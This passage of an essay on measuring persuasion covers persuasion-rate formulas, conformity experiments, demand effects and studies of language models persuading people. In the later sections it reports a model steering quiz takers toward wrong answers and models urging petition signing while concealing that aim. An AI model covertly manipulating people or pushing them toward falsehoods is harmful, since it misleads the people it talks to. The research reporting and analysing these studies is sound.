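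None of this shows how far any recipient's state moved. If a commuter's belief goes from exactly 0.24 to exactly 0.26, the total variation distance between her two states is 1, the maximum, just as it would be if her belief had gone from exactly 0.02 to exactly 0.90. A large change in action therefore requires many recipients to change, but each may change only slightly. The change also doesn't have to be in belief, since the obliging commuter took the tunnel with her belief about the bridge still at 0.05.

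The argument also fails if the message can bypass the recipient. Suppose the commuter is asleep when the passenger says "Take the tunnel", and the self-driving car's voice control changes the route. The message has changed the car's state without changing hers.

### Votes in towns with Fox News

In the examples so far, everyone who was meant to get the message got it. Outside the laboratory, researchers often know where a message was available but not who received it. The persuasion rate that economists commonly report comes from a well-known study of television news in which researchers had to deal with this problem.

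In *The Fox News Effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan studied how the arrival of a conservative television channel affected voting. Cable systems in 20% of US towns added Fox News between October 1996 and November 2000. DellaVigna and Kaplan argue that, after controlling for certain other differences between towns, which ones had the channel by 2000 was largely a matter of chance. Across 9,256 towns, the Republican share of the presidential vote between 1996 and 2000 shifted toward Republicans by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns with the channel than in those without it.

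Most people in those towns didn't watch Fox News, so the effect on those who did was presumably larger. To estimate it, they proposed a measure that Jun and Lee write as

f = (y_T − y_C)/(e_T − e_C) × 1/(1 − y₀).

Here y_T and y_C are the shares of people voting Republican in towns with and without the channel on cable, and e_T and e_C are the shares watching it. Some people in towns without it on cable could still watch by satellite, so e_C isn't zero. The share who would vote Republican without watching is y₀, which nobody can observe directly, so researchers often use y_C instead. The first fraction scales the effect up to allow for people who didn't watch, and the second leaves out people who would have voted Republican anyway.

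The 2006 working paper concluded that Fox News had convinced 3 to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican. The published version added estimates of 12% and 28%, based on a narrower definition of a viewer. In one comparison, the Republican vote share was 0.42 points higher in towns with the channel. Its presence on cable raised the share of people who would recall watching it in the past week by an estimated 12.7 points, but raised the share whose viewing diaries showed at least half an hour of it by only 3.7 points. Dividing the same gain in votes by these two estimates of exposure, with a small correction for turnout, gives persuasion rates of 3.4% and 11.6%.

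### Persuasion rates above 100%

Jun and Lee point out that the two fractions in the formula can describe different people. The first estimates the effect on those who watch the channel only if it is available. The second adjusts for the share of the whole population that would have voted Republican anyway, which may be higher or lower than the share among those viewers.

Suppose researchers choose 100 of 200 commuters at random and lend them radios, without which nobody can hear the warning. Only 20 of the 100 switch their radios on. In the group with radios, 62 take the tunnel, against 50 in the group without. The formula gives

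0.12/0.20 × 1/0.50 = 1.2,

or a persuasion rate of 120%, which is impossible. It can happen if people who always take the tunnel don't bother to listen to news about the bridge. All 20 listeners would then have taken the bridge, and the warning persuaded 12 of them, or 60%. The formula doubles this to allow for listeners who were going to take the tunnel anyway, but there weren't any.

The persuasion rate for all 100 commuters depends on what the other 80 would have done if they had listened. Of these, 50 take the tunnel anyway and 30 take the bridge. If there is no backlash, the warning would have persuaded anywhere from none to all of those 30, so the rate is between 12/50 and 42/50, or 24% and 84%.

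Jun and Lee show that the general lower limit is

(y_T − y_C)/(1 − y_C).

A researcher can calculate this limit without knowing who received the message. The usual measure equals the limit divided by e_T − e_C, so it is higher than the limit whenever the message has a positive effect and some people's exposure doesn't depend on the message's availability.

Jun and Lee checked how much this matters by reanalysing several studies, including an experiment by Chen and Yang that gave students in China access to the uncensored internet. Across 11 outcomes, the usual measure had a median of 101% and a maximum of 193%. For buying a tool to get round censorship, it was 101%, while Jun and Lee estimated a persuasion rate of between 50% and 85% for all the students, and 77% for those who became active users only because of the experiment. The usual measure can also be lower than their estimate. For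 ranking foreign websites highly, it was 36%, compared with 41% for the students whose use depended on the experiment.

In another study, researchers offered people free subscriptions to the *Washington Post* before an election for governor. About 35% of those offered the paper voted Democratic, compared with 30% of the others, while the offer raised the share who read a newspaper several times a week only from 50% to 56%. The usual measure, which involves dividing the 5-point difference in votes by the 6-point difference in reading, was 110%. Jun and Lee's range for everyone in the sample was 7% to 63%. They estimated 81% for people who read regularly only because of the offer, but with an 80% confidence interval of 12% to 100%.

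A reanalysis of the Fox News data found that the persuasion rate for the whole population could be anything from about 1% to nearly 100%. For people who watched only because the channel was on their cable, it was at least 12% or 38%, depending on how the reanalysis adjusted for differences between places. These figures are no lower than the original estimates of 12% and 28%, which use the same definition of a viewer. The original study may therefore not have overstated the effect on those viewers, but applying its estimates to everyone else would be a mistake.

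### When the measure is too high

All the lower bounds on group persuasion so far depend on something close to random assignment of who gets the message, or at least who is offered it. Without that, the same calculation can give an upper bound. Jun and Lee (2026), in *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions*, reanalysed surveys from around 56 televised debates in seven countries. The outcome was whether people voted for the candidate they had named before the election. People interviewed after a debate were also closer to election day, when more voters have made up their minds. This tends to exaggerate the debate's effect, so Jun and Lee treat the measured difference as a maximum. They estimate that debates raised the share of consistent voters by at most 0.7 percentage points, with a persuasion rate of at most about 3%.

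Whether researchers find backlash in such a study can depend on how they define the outcome. Suppose a debate persuades a woman to switch candidates. If interviewers reach her only after the debate, she names her new choice and then votes for it, so she counts as consistent. If they ask her before the debate and compare her answer with her vote, she counts as inconsistent. The debate had the same effect on her either way, but the second method records it as movement away from the desired outcome.

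A measured change in action is a conservative estimate of persuasion when people are offered the message at random and the researcher compares everyone who was offered it with everyone who wasn't. Backlash then makes the true persuasion rate higher than the measured one. The estimate can be too high if people already inclined to act seek the message out, if a control message discourages the action, or if the researcher uses the wrong denominator when scaling the effect up to those who received the message. Chance can also make it too high, especially if a researcher tests twenty messages and reports only the most successful.

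People in the two groups can also affect one another. If commuters who hear the warning phone friends who didn't, some of those friends will take the tunnel too, and the difference between the groups will understate the effect. But if so many warned commuters take the tunnel that some of the others go back to the bridge, the difference will overstate the effect.

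## Whether a change of belief can be inferred from a change of action

Researchers may know that a message changed what someone did without knowing whether it changed what she believed. They can't infer this from one choice, because the choice depends on what she stands to lose as well as on how likely she thinks the loss is.

Suppose the passenger's warning raises the commuter's probability that the bridge is closed from 0.20 to 0.30. Her expected delay on the bridge rises from 8 minutes to 12, which is more than the tunnel's 10, so she takes the tunnel. Now suppose her probability stays at 0.02, but pleasing the passenger is worth 9.5 minutes to her. On balance the tunnel costs her only half a minute, and she takes it when

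40p > 0.5, that is, when p > 0.0125.

Her belief of 0.02 is above that threshold, so she takes the tunnel again. The warning raised her belief above the threshold in the first case and lowered the threshold below her belief in the second.

A researcher who knows the threshold can tell from an action which side of it the belief is on. When the judge convicts, we know she puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 or higher, because she minds both kinds of wrong verdict equally. Researchers rarely know a real recipient's threshold.

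### Changing what is at stake

Watching more than one choice helps. Suppose a researcher could lengthen or shorten the tunnel detour and find the longest one that the commuter would accept. If a closed bridge would cost her L minutes, and pleasing the passenger is worth g minutes, that longest detour is

D = pL + g.

One commuter believes the warning, puts the probability that the bridge is closed at 0.2575, and doesn't care what her passenger thinks. Another puts the probability at 0.02 but would give up 9.5 minutes to please her passenger. If a closed bridge would delay them by 40 minutes (L = 40), both accept a detour of up to 10.3 minutes. If it would delay them by 80 minutes, the first accepts up to 20.6 minutes and the second only 11.1. The length of the possible delay affects a commuter who believes the warning much more than one who is being polite.

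This works only if g stays the same when L changes. A longer delay would also hold up the passenger, so a considerate driver might be more willing to oblige him. The researcher would then mistake some of her consideration for belief.

### Different beliefs behind the same choices

Even a complete record of someone's choices may not reveal her beliefs when the value of an outcome depends on the state of the world, which for the commuter means whether the bridge is open or closed. *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences* (Karni and Schmeidler, 1980) gives life insurance and the loss of irreplaceable heirlooms as examples. It also reports the economist Kenneth Arrow's claim that observation can't uniquely separate tastes from beliefs in such cases.

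The algebra behind this is short. Let p(s) be the probability someone gives to state s, and v(x, s) the value to her of outcome x in that state. She chooses the action with the highest total of p(s)v(x, s) across states, so her choices depend only on these products. Now take any other set of probabilities q(s), as long as q is positive wherever p is, and define

v′(x, s) = p(s)v(x, s)/q(s).

Then q(s)v′(x, s) = p(s)v(x, s), so someone with beliefs q and values v′ would make the same choices as someone with beliefs p and values v.

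For example, one commuter thinks the bridge is closed with probability 0.30 and minds a lost minute equally on any day. Another, a nurse, thinks the probability is 0.10. The bridge usually closes because of a crash, and her hospital needs her more on those days, so a minute lost when the bridge is closed matters to her 27/7 (about 3.9) times as much as one lost when it is open.

| | Weight on a minute lost if the bridge is closed | Weight on a minute lost if it is open | Bridge | Tunnel |
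|---|---|---|---|---|
| First commuter | 0.30 × 1 = 0.30 | 0.70 × 1 = 0.70 | 12.0 | 10.0 |
| Nurse | 0.10 × 3.86 = 0.39 | 0.90 × 1 = 0.90 | 15.4 | 12.9 |

The last two columns give the weighted delay on each route. Both women find the bridge 1.2 times as bad as the tunnel, and they would agree about any other pair of routes because their weights are both in the ratio 3 to 7. Changing L wouldn't distinguish them, since the nurse's longest acceptable detour would also rise by 0.30 minutes for each extra minute of L.

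Offering them bets on the bridge wouldn't reveal their beliefs either, if the nurse also has more use for money on days when it closes. A researcher can assume that a prize is worth the same in every state, whether the bridge is open or closed, and then calculate probabilities from the bets, but the bets can't confirm that assumption. According to *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, this standard calculation may give different probabilities from the method Karni and Schmeidler proposed, even when someone's preferences don't appear to depend on the state.

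### Extra data that would identify the belief

Their method adds a second set of preferences to the person's ordinary choices between actions. In this second set, the person compares lotteries whose probabilities the researcher states. In their example, a football fan is choosing between watching a match in an open stadium and watching it on television. He can say in advance which he would prefer if the forecast gave a 15% chance of rain. He must also be able to compare sitting in the stadium in the rain with sitting at home while the sun shines.

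These comparisons reveal how much he values each outcome in each state, written u(x, s), because his own beliefs about the weather play no part. His ordinary choices reveal the combined weights, w(x, s). Karni and Schmeidler assume that within any one state the two sets of preferences agree, which means that, leaving aside constants that don't affect his choices,

w(x, s) = c(s)u(x, s)

for some number c(s). Scaling these numbers so that they add up to 1 gives his probabilities. The nurse's ordinary choices give weights in the ratio 3 to 7, and her stated comparisons give values in the ratio 27 to 7. Dividing one by the other leaves 1 to 9, so her probability of closure is 0.10.

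A related theory by Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, requires a person's actual preferences to be consistent with those they would have under a hypothetical set of probabilities. But *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* points out that the researcher picks this set arbitrarily and that the theory may not give unique beliefs. The earlier method by Karni and Schmeidler gives unique beliefs.

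Karni and Schmeidler admit that it is hard to picture someone actually choosing between rain in the stadium and sunshine at home. But they note that people sometimes choose between different sets of probabilities, as when a traveller cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land. For most such comparisons, though, a researcher would have to ask the person which option they prefer, and the inferred belief would then rest partly on what the person said.

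Someone studying persuasion has an advantage here, because she needs only the change in belief. Suppose the longest detour that the first commuter would accept rises from 8 minutes to 12 after the warning, and the nurse's does too. The first commuter's probability has gone from 0.20 to 0.30, and the nurse's from about 0.06 to 0.10. In both cases, the odds of a closure have risen by a factor of 12/7, or about 1.7. The researcher can calculate this without knowing how much either woman minds being late, because the values are the same before and after and cancel out:

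(odds with the message)/(odds without it) = (ratio of weights with the message)/(ratio of weights without it).

The cancellation works only if the message does not change the recipient's values. The warning does change the obliging commuter's values, because it gives her a new reason to take the tunnel. Her probability stays at 0.02, but the longest detour she will accept rises from 0.8 minutes to 10.3, so the researcher would wrongly conclude that her probability had risen to about 0.26.

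### Public compliance and private acceptance

Social psychologists have approached the same problem by changing the circumstances in which people respond. In "An Analysis of Compliant Behavior" (1953), Leon Festinger distinguished public compliance alone from public compliance with private acceptance, which an open textbook's Chapter 6, "Influencing and Conforming," describes as a real change of opinion. He expected only public compliance from people who faced punishment for refusing and couldn't leave, but private acceptance as well from people who wanted to stay in a relationship with those influencing them.

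Kelman contrasted compliance with two kinds of acceptance. In identification, a person adopts an opinion because it belongs to a relationship that matters to them, as a new recruit might adopt the views of an officer they admire. The person believes the opinion, but the belief depends on the relationship. In internalization, a person accepts an opinion because it fits their existing values and beliefs. Kelman designed the model to separate superficial, temporary changes from lasting ones that become part of a person's beliefs and values.

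He tested it with the taped interviews on school segregation, reported in Kelman (1958), in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*. One speaker appeared to control funds that mattered to the students, another was socially attractive, another was an expert, and the fourth had no special standing. The students filled in three questionnaires. They signed the first and expected the speaker to see it. The second was anonymous but came straight after the interview, while the speaker was still on their minds. The third was also anonymous and came a week or two later in a different setting. Kelman expected these patterns:

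| How the students accept the message | Signed, shown to the speaker | Anonymous, straight after | Anonymous, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | agree | don't agree | don't agree |
| Identification | agree | agree | don't agree |
| Internalization | agree | agree | agree |

The results broadly matched compliance for the powerful speaker, identification for the attractive one and internalization for the expert.

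The difference between the students' answers to the first two questionnaires is fairly clear evidence of compliance, because little changed except who would see the answers. The third questionnaire is harder to interpret. Time had passed and the setting had changed, so the students might have dropped the attractive speaker's opinion because they were no longer thinking about him or because they had forgotten his arguments.

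### Wrong answers about the length of a line

Unlike opinions about schools, the question in Asch's *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (1956) had a correct answer that people could see. He sat a male student among seven to nine others who were secretly working with Asch. On each of 18 trials, everyone said aloud which of three lines was as long as a standard line, with the student answering second to last. On 12 of these trials, the others all gave the same wrong answer, which was off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches.

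The 123 students in the main experiment gave wrong answers on 36.8% of the 12 trials. Another 37 students, who wrote down their answers without knowing anyone else's, were wrong on 0.7%. About a quarter of the main group gave no wrong answers, and 27% gave at least eight.

To test how much this depended on speaking in public, Asch had the student write his answers in another version of the experiment. The experimenter told him he had arrived too late to join in the announcements, so he wrote his answers after listening to the others. The error rate fell to 12.5%. The type of error also changed. On half of the 12 trials, the others chose the worse of the two wrong lines. In the main experiment, 81% of students' errors on those trials matched the others' choice, but the students who wrote their answers never chose that line.

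If we take these rates at face value, writing removed about two thirds of the errors that the group had caused, since

(36.8 − 12.5)/(36.8 − 0.7) ≈ 0.67.

But only 14 students wrote their answers, and Asch didn't claim that the difference from the main experiment was statistically conclusive. They also came in as latecomers and may have felt less like members of the group.

The remaining errors don't show that anyone believed the group. All but one of the 14 students assumed that the experimenter would compare their written answers with the others', so their answers weren't fully private. They said this hadn't affected their judgments, but Asch gave that claim little weight because he had found that people badly underestimated how much helpful circumstances had contributed to their independence.

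Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), tried to make the answers more private. They distinguished normative influence, the pressure to meet other people's expectations, from informational influence, in which a person treats others' answers as evidence about reality. Normative influence can lead a person to say things she disbelieves, whereas informational influence works by changing what she believes.

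In their anonymous condition, partitions separated the participants, who answered by pressing buttons. Lights appeared to show what the other three people had chosen, but an accomplice controlled them. Each participant faced 24 trials with a wrong majority, half of them with the lines in view and half from memory. The average numbers of errors in the majority's direction were:

| Condition | Participants | Lines in view | From memory | Total |
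|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 13 | 3.00 | 4.08 | 7.08 |
| Anonymous | 13 | 2.77 | 3.15 | 5.92 |
| Anonymous, with a group prize | 15 | 5.60 | 6.87 | 12.47 |
| Anonymous, own answer first written on an erasable pad | 11 | 1.63 | 2.27 | 3.90 |
| Anonymous, own answer first written on paper | 11 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 1.37 |

Anonymity removed only about a sixth of the errors. Deutsch and Gerard report the difference as highly significant, but if their participants varied as much as Asch's did, two groups of 13 were far too small to establish it. They suggest that the remaining errors came partly from informational influence, since people make hardly any errors when they judge lines with no one else present. That comparison relies on Asch's control group, which he tested under somewhat different conditions. Many participants also didn't realise that the others couldn't identify their answers,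 so some of the errors may still have been attempts to fit in.

Recording a recipient's opinion before trying to persuade her might make her harder to influence. In the last two rows of the table, errors fell from 5.92 to 1.37 when participants first wrote their own answer on a sheet of paper, even though the researchers had said they wouldn't collect it. The same might happen to a Diplomacy player who has to enter her planned moves before a round, or a voter who rates a policy before reading about it.

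### What happens when the passenger gets out

Keeping the action private rules out the explanation that the recipient responds in order to be seen responding. If the commuter still takes the tunnel when nobody will ever know which way she went, she isn't doing it for an audience. But her reason may still have nothing to do with the bridge. For example, she may have promised her passenger that she would take the tunnel, and dislike breaking promises even in secret.

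A private questionnaire can also miss a sincere belief. A man who accepts a friend's high opinion of a film may praise it at dinner, then find when he answers the questionnaire alone that he can't remember why he liked it. He meant what he said at dinner, but his opinion depended on having the friend there to defend it.

A researcher can go further than hiding the choice from the source of the message, and remove the source. Suppose a passenger has told a commuter to take the tunnel instead of the bridge, and he gets out at a petrol station before the turning. If she then drives to the bridge, his presence was probably keeping her on course for the tunnel. If she carries on to the tunnel, she isn't avoiding an argument in the car, though she may be expecting him to ask about the trip tomorrow. The researcher also has to make sure that changing course is still easy, because a driver already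 in the tunnel queue may stay there to avoid losing time by turning round.

Measuring an action after a delay makes momentary pressure a less likely explanation for it, and gives people time to think. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) mentions, in its review of earlier work, that the effects of conversations with language models can last for weeks. Politeness toward a program seems unlikely to last that long, but habit could. The obliging commuter may keep using the tunnel because its phone reception is better than she expected, without ever having believed that the bridge was closed.

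A change in action that fades can still have come from a real change of belief. A commuter who believed a message that the bridge was closed should go back to using it as soon as it reopens. A researcher who tests belief by seeing whether the change in action lasts therefore needs a claim whose truth doesn't change in the meantime, and has to check whether the recipient has heard anything new about it.

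### Choices that the message never mentioned

The convinced commuter's belief also led her to warn her husband about the bridge, and might lead her to rebook a delivery due to cross it. An effect like this on choices the message never mentioned is called transfer. A test of transfer works best when belief and the competing explanation predict different actions.

The passenger's warning might have worked by making the commuter like the tunnel more. To test this, the researcher could offer her a ferry that takes 9 minutes longer than an open bridge. She should take the ferry if she believes the bridge is closed, since it is quicker than the tunnel, but stay with the tunnel if she has only come to prefer it. To find out whether she is merely pleasing her passenger, the researcher could have a stranger who is crossing the river ask her for directions once the passenger has gone, since she gains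 nothing from sending the stranger on a needless detour.

A failure to transfer is weaker evidence, because people don't work out everything that follows from what they believe. The commuter may forget that the delivery comes over the bridge. Transfer can also come from a general rule rather than the particular belief. Someone who has decided to do whatever her passenger suggests about anything to do with the river would pass several of these tests. The more varied the choices, the more complicated such a rule has to be, until believing the warning is the simpler explanation.

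### Paying people to be right

Researchers can also pay people for accuracy, so that going along with a message they don't believe may lose them money. Schoenegger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, paid people for correct answers in an online quiz while either another person or the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them toward a right or a wrong answer. The model was more successful than the human persuaders, who also had money at stake. When it argued for wrong answers, the quiz takers became less accurate and earned less.

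Someone who knew the right answer and gave a wrong one to be agreeable would have been paying for the privilege. This counts against politeness as an explanation, but how strongly depends on how sure she was. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a correct one earns £1, and she gives the persuader's answer a probability of p. Going along with him when she favours the other answer costs her, on average,

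£1 × (1 − 2p).

If p is 0.05, agreeing costs her 90 pence. If p is 0.45, agreeing costs 10 pence, and if she has no idea which answer is right, it costs nothing. Payment is therefore a much stronger test for people who started out confident than for people who were guessing. A researcher could compare the two groups, or raise the payment and see whether people agree less often.

The effect of a reward also depends on who receives it. Deutsch and Gerard offered theatre tickets to members of the five groups that made the fewest errors. Copying a wrong answer could only hurt a group's chances, yet errors more than doubled, from 5.92 to 12.47. Seven of the 15 participants mentioned feeling an obligation to the others, and none did in the condition without a prize. Deutsch and Gerard therefore attribute the increase to normative influence. But the prize might also have led participants to think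 the others were being more careful, which would make the others' answers better evidence.

Researchers can also pay for an honest probability. Suppose the commuter reports a probability r that the bridge is closed. She starts with £S and loses S(1 − r)² if it is closed and Sr² if it is open. Her expected loss is lowest when r equals her true probability p. Now suppose she also wants to please the passenger, and that reporting r is worth kr pounds to her for that reason. Her best report is then

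r = p + k/(2S).

If her belief p is 0.02 and k is £0.50, she reports 0.27 when £1 is at stake, but 0.045 when £10 is. Politeness affects her report less as the stake S rises, while her belief stays the same, so a researcher can estimate p by using several values of S.

The nurse's report may still differ from her belief. If money matters to her 3.9 times as much on closure days, she does best by reporting 0.30 even though she believes 0.10, however large S is. The method also works only for claims that somebody can check, so it can be used to ask whether a bridge is closed but not whether taxes are too high. And people who stand to earn money may think harder about a message than they otherwise would, so their answers may not show how the message affects people who aren't being paid.

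### Answers are actions too

Asking people what they believe still requires inferring belief from action, because answering a question is an action. A person can give an answer for reasons other than thinking it true. For example, participants in a study may work out what the researchers are looking for and respond accordingly, which is called a demand effect.

Moore and colleagues measured persuasion by asking people to rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100. People then discussed the claim with a language model and rated their agreement again after each of the model's messages. The model argued for the claim if the first rating was 50 or below, and against it otherwise. In the control condition, the conversation was about something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats.

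This control helps with one problem. Ratings that start out low tend to rise a little on a second try, and high ones tend to fall, simply because people don't answer in exactly the same way twice. Since the model always argues in the direction of that drift, it would appear to persuade people even if it had no effect. The same drift should occur in the control group, so comparing the groups removes it. (The published totals leave only nine conversations for the control, however, so they measure it very roughly.)

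Demand effects are harder to remove this way. Someone who has just spent several minutes hearing from the program that social media makes people stupid knows which way her rating is supposed to go, unlike someone who has been talking about dogs. In a separate analysis, Moore and colleagues found that about half of the participants barely changed their ratings, while the others changed theirs a lot early on and then drifted partly back. The second group may have been impressed at first and then had second thoughts, or they may have started out agreeable and become less so, and their ratings would look the same in either case.

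Researchers sometimes treat a public acknowledgement as evidence that a belief has changed. On the Reddit forum Change My View, people post an opinion and award a badge, called a delta, to anyone who changes it. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) used these badges in *Change My View?* to study belief revision in about 3,000 discussions. They warn that the badges almost certainly undercount smaller changes of mind, and they treat their findings as a conservative estimate of how often persuasion happens.

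Badges could also overstate how often beliefs changed. Conceding a point or offering a compromise was the strongest predictor that a reply would earn a badge, and showing empathy was the second strongest. Replies that attacked the poster's assumptions were less likely to earn one. Freeborn and colleagues conclude that effective public reasoning depends on how people relate to each other as well as on evidence. But posters might also award badges to courteous opponents out of politeness, without having changed their minds. Asking posters for their opinion again a month later, where their opponents couldn't see the answer, would help to distinguish politeness from a change of belief.

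Demand effects may still be small in most studies, and researchers can measure them. In "Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand" (2018), de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth told some participants that the researchers expected high responses and others that the researchers expected low ones. The gap between the two groups gives a rough limit on how much guessing the researchers' wishes could affect responses in an ordinary study. Across 11 standard tasks, the gap averaged a modest 0.13 standard deviations. Many of these tasks involved choices with real money, such as how much to give to a stranger, so the problem isn't limited to questionnaires.

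Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in "Demand Effects in Survey Experiments", repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them, chosen at random, what the researchers expected. This didn't change the results. Even paying people to respond as the researchers hoped didn't consistently change their responses.

These results make it unlikely that large changes of opinion in online surveys are mostly attempts to please a researcher. They are weaker evidence about attempts to please a persuader, because an anonymous participant has little reason to please a political scientist she will never meet, while a commuter has more reason to please a passenger who shares her car.

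## What happens when attitudes and actions are both measured in people

Researchers who measure both attitudes and actions in the same people don't have to infer one from the other. They can assign messages at random and see whether the messages that change people's ratings also change what people do. If ratings and actions always changed together, a questionnaire would be enough to measure persuasion, and much of the argument about how to define it would matter little in practice.

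### Petitions signed after a chat with a program

The largest experiment of this kind is by Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*. They recruited 14,779 UK adults for two studies, in September 2025 and March 2026, and assigned each person a real petition. One petition asked for seats in parliament to match how people vote, and another asked for an end to the suffering of mother pigs.

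Participants rated their support for the petition and for the organisation behind it on seven-point scales. They then chatted with a language model for about seven minutes. In the persuasive conversations, the model tried to get them to sign without revealing this aim. In the control conversations, it discussed a neutral subject such as fluoride or recycling. Participants repeated the ratings before they had a chance to sign, so signing can't have changed the ratings.

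To sign, a participant had to go to a separate website, enter her name and email address, and agree to receive emails from the organisation. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. Demand effects could still contribute, but signing is a more burdensome way to please a researcher than ticking a higher number.

The persuasive chat raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second, compared with the neutral chat. Participants in the first study also gave the organisation about 8 pence more from a bonus payment. In the second study, support for the petition rose by 0.15 standard deviations. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed 0.5, so the 19.7-point increase in signing was at least 0.39 standard deviations.

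The second study compared eight strategies. The issue-information strategy gave people facts and evidence about the cause. Another had them plan when, where and how they would act, and a third led them from agreeing with a value to pledging to sign. A combined strategy let the model use whichever techniques it liked. All eight raised signing, and these are four of the results:

| Strategy | Effect on signing |
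|---|---|
| Combined | +23.7 points |
| Planning when, where and how to act | +21.2 points |
| Step-by-step commitment | +20.6 points |
| Issue information | +16.2 points |

Issue information was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures. Similarly, in the first study, it raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200, but it raised signing by about 12 points, compared with 13 for the random prompts.

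Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the effect on petition support correlated with the effect on signing. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and prompt type in the first study and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. They conclude that research on attitudes may be a poor guide to how AI persuasion affects behaviour.

### What fifteen averages can show

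The correlation of 0.05 is based on only 15 points, each the average for a whole condition, so it doesn't show that there is no relationship. By the standard formula, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.47 to 0.55. The correlation of 0.18 is based on eight averages, and the true value could be anywhere from −0.60 to 0.79. Pooling the two studies narrows the range to between about −0.37 and 0.51, which makes a very strong link unlikely but leaves a moderate one plausible.

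In the same two studies, the conditions in which participants said they had learned more also changed their attitudes more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85, so a strong link with signing would probably have shown up. The correlations between learning and signing were −0.15 and −0.16.

The signing effects also varied little, so there was little variation for attitudes to predict. They ranged over only 7.5 points in the second study, while the effects on support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. Roughly a third of the variance among the eight signing effects was probably chance, since the researchers' test for differences between strategies gave a statistic of 22.4 and chance alone would give about 7 on average. That much noise would reduce even a perfect correlation to about 0.8.

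A more basic problem is that averages don't show what happened within each person. Suppose two strategies each reach 1,000 people. An informative one makes 400 people more favourable to the petition, and 200 of them sign because of it. A rousing one makes only 200 people more favourable, but all of them sign because of it. The informative strategy changes twice as many attitudes but gets the same number of signatures, even though everyone who signed because of either strategy had become more favourable to the petition.

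Better evidence comes from strategies that barely changed ratings. The smallest effect on support was 0.02 standard deviations, yet every strategy raised signing by at least 16.2 percentage points. At least 16 in every 100 people therefore signed because they had the persuasive conversation instead of the neutral one. Suppose the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If each of those signers had moved up the scale by one point, average support would have risen by about 0.11 standard deviations. So under the strategy that changed support least, most of the extra signers probably didn't move up the scale, unless other people moved down it.

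### Moving people who already agree

Attitudes changed mostly among participants who hadn't supported the petition beforehand, while signing increased mostly among those who had. Political campaigners similarly distinguish persuasion, which wins over people who don't agree, from mobilization, which gets people who already agree to act.

A supporter who starts at 7 on a seven-point scale can't score any higher, even if their attitude becomes stronger. Hackenburg and colleagues report a check suggesting that this ceiling doesn't explain the pattern. They suggest that changing minds and prompting action are separate processes.

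A single process could also produce this pattern. Suppose people sign once their support passes 6.2, but the questionnaire records only whole numbers. A sympathiser who moves from 6.1 to 6.3 ticks 6 both times and signs. A sceptic who moves from 3 to 5 changes her rating much more and doesn't sign. But if this explanation is right, a strategy that barely changes ratings should collect few signatures, unless its small effects happen to fall on people just below the threshold.

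On the action view, the model persuaded any sympathiser who signed and would not have signed otherwise. Her rating doesn't matter.

On the mind view, whether the model persuaded a sympathiser who signed depends on which mental state counts. If only her attitude to the cause counts, the model mobilized her without persuading her. But the mind view also covers persuading someone to do something, and she may have decided to sign, or come to think that her signature would make a difference. The attitude scales measured neither of these changes. One of the eight strategies gave people evidence that individual actions have measurable results. A sympathiser who signed because of that evidence changed her mind about signing, even if her opinion about pigs stayed the same.

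The planning strategy is harder to classify. A commuter who already believes the bridge is closed may still drive toward it out of habit. If her passenger says "Your turning's coming up" and she takes the tunnel, most people would say he reminded her rather than persuaded her. The bare action definition counts this as persuasion, but the stricter version does not, because it requires the message to give a reason for the action.

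We can therefore reasonably say that the models persuaded some sympathisers to sign, without having to persuade them that the cause was good. It is less clear how many signed for reasons the model gave. Since all eight strategies worked about equally well, much of the effect may have come from something the strategies shared, such as a direct request from an attentive conversation partner.

### Professional canvassers and a one-pound bonus

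*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, compared AI with professional fundraisers. In the donation experiment, participants chatted by text with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Participants who chatted with Claude were 6.0 points more likely to give something than those who chatted with a canvasser.

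That figure compares two persuasive messages, so it doesn't show how many people either persuaded. Suppose 56% gave after talking to the AI and 50% after talking to a canvasser, a difference of 6 points. If 20% would have given without either conversation, both the AI and the canvassers persuaded many people. If 50% would have, the difference is still 6 points, but the canvassers had no overall effect.

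The experiment's control group was 341 people who had a neutral chat with an AI. Compared with them, people the AI tried to persuade gave an average of 21.3 percentage points more of their bonus, and people the canvassers tried to persuade gave 6.6 points more. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore describe the AI as more than three times as effective as the canvassers.

However, every group had a conversation. If the neutral chat lowered donations by 3 points compared with no conversation, the AI would be five times as effective as the canvassers against that baseline, but its lead would still be 14.7 points.

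Among people who gave something, those who talked to the AI also gave 12.9 percentage points more of the bonus than those who talked to a canvasser. Random assignment made the full groups comparable, but different kinds of people may have chosen to give in each group. The difference therefore doesn't show that the AI made the same people give more.

In a separate experiment with canvassers from the same firm, the AI also changed policy attitudes by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did, on a 100-point scale. So the AI was better at both changing attitudes and raising money. This doesn't contradict the petition study, because the comparison covers only one pair of persuaders and the AI used different strategies in the two experiments. In the donation experiment, it explained what individual gifts achieve, partly because that approach had worked in the petition study.

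About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the donation participants another £1 to keep or share. Neither the AI's effect nor the canvassers' was still detectable. Under the action definition, the original conversations count as persuasion because they changed the earlier donations, but this result suggests they didn't leave people with a lasting inclination to give.

### Convincing advice and unchanged donations

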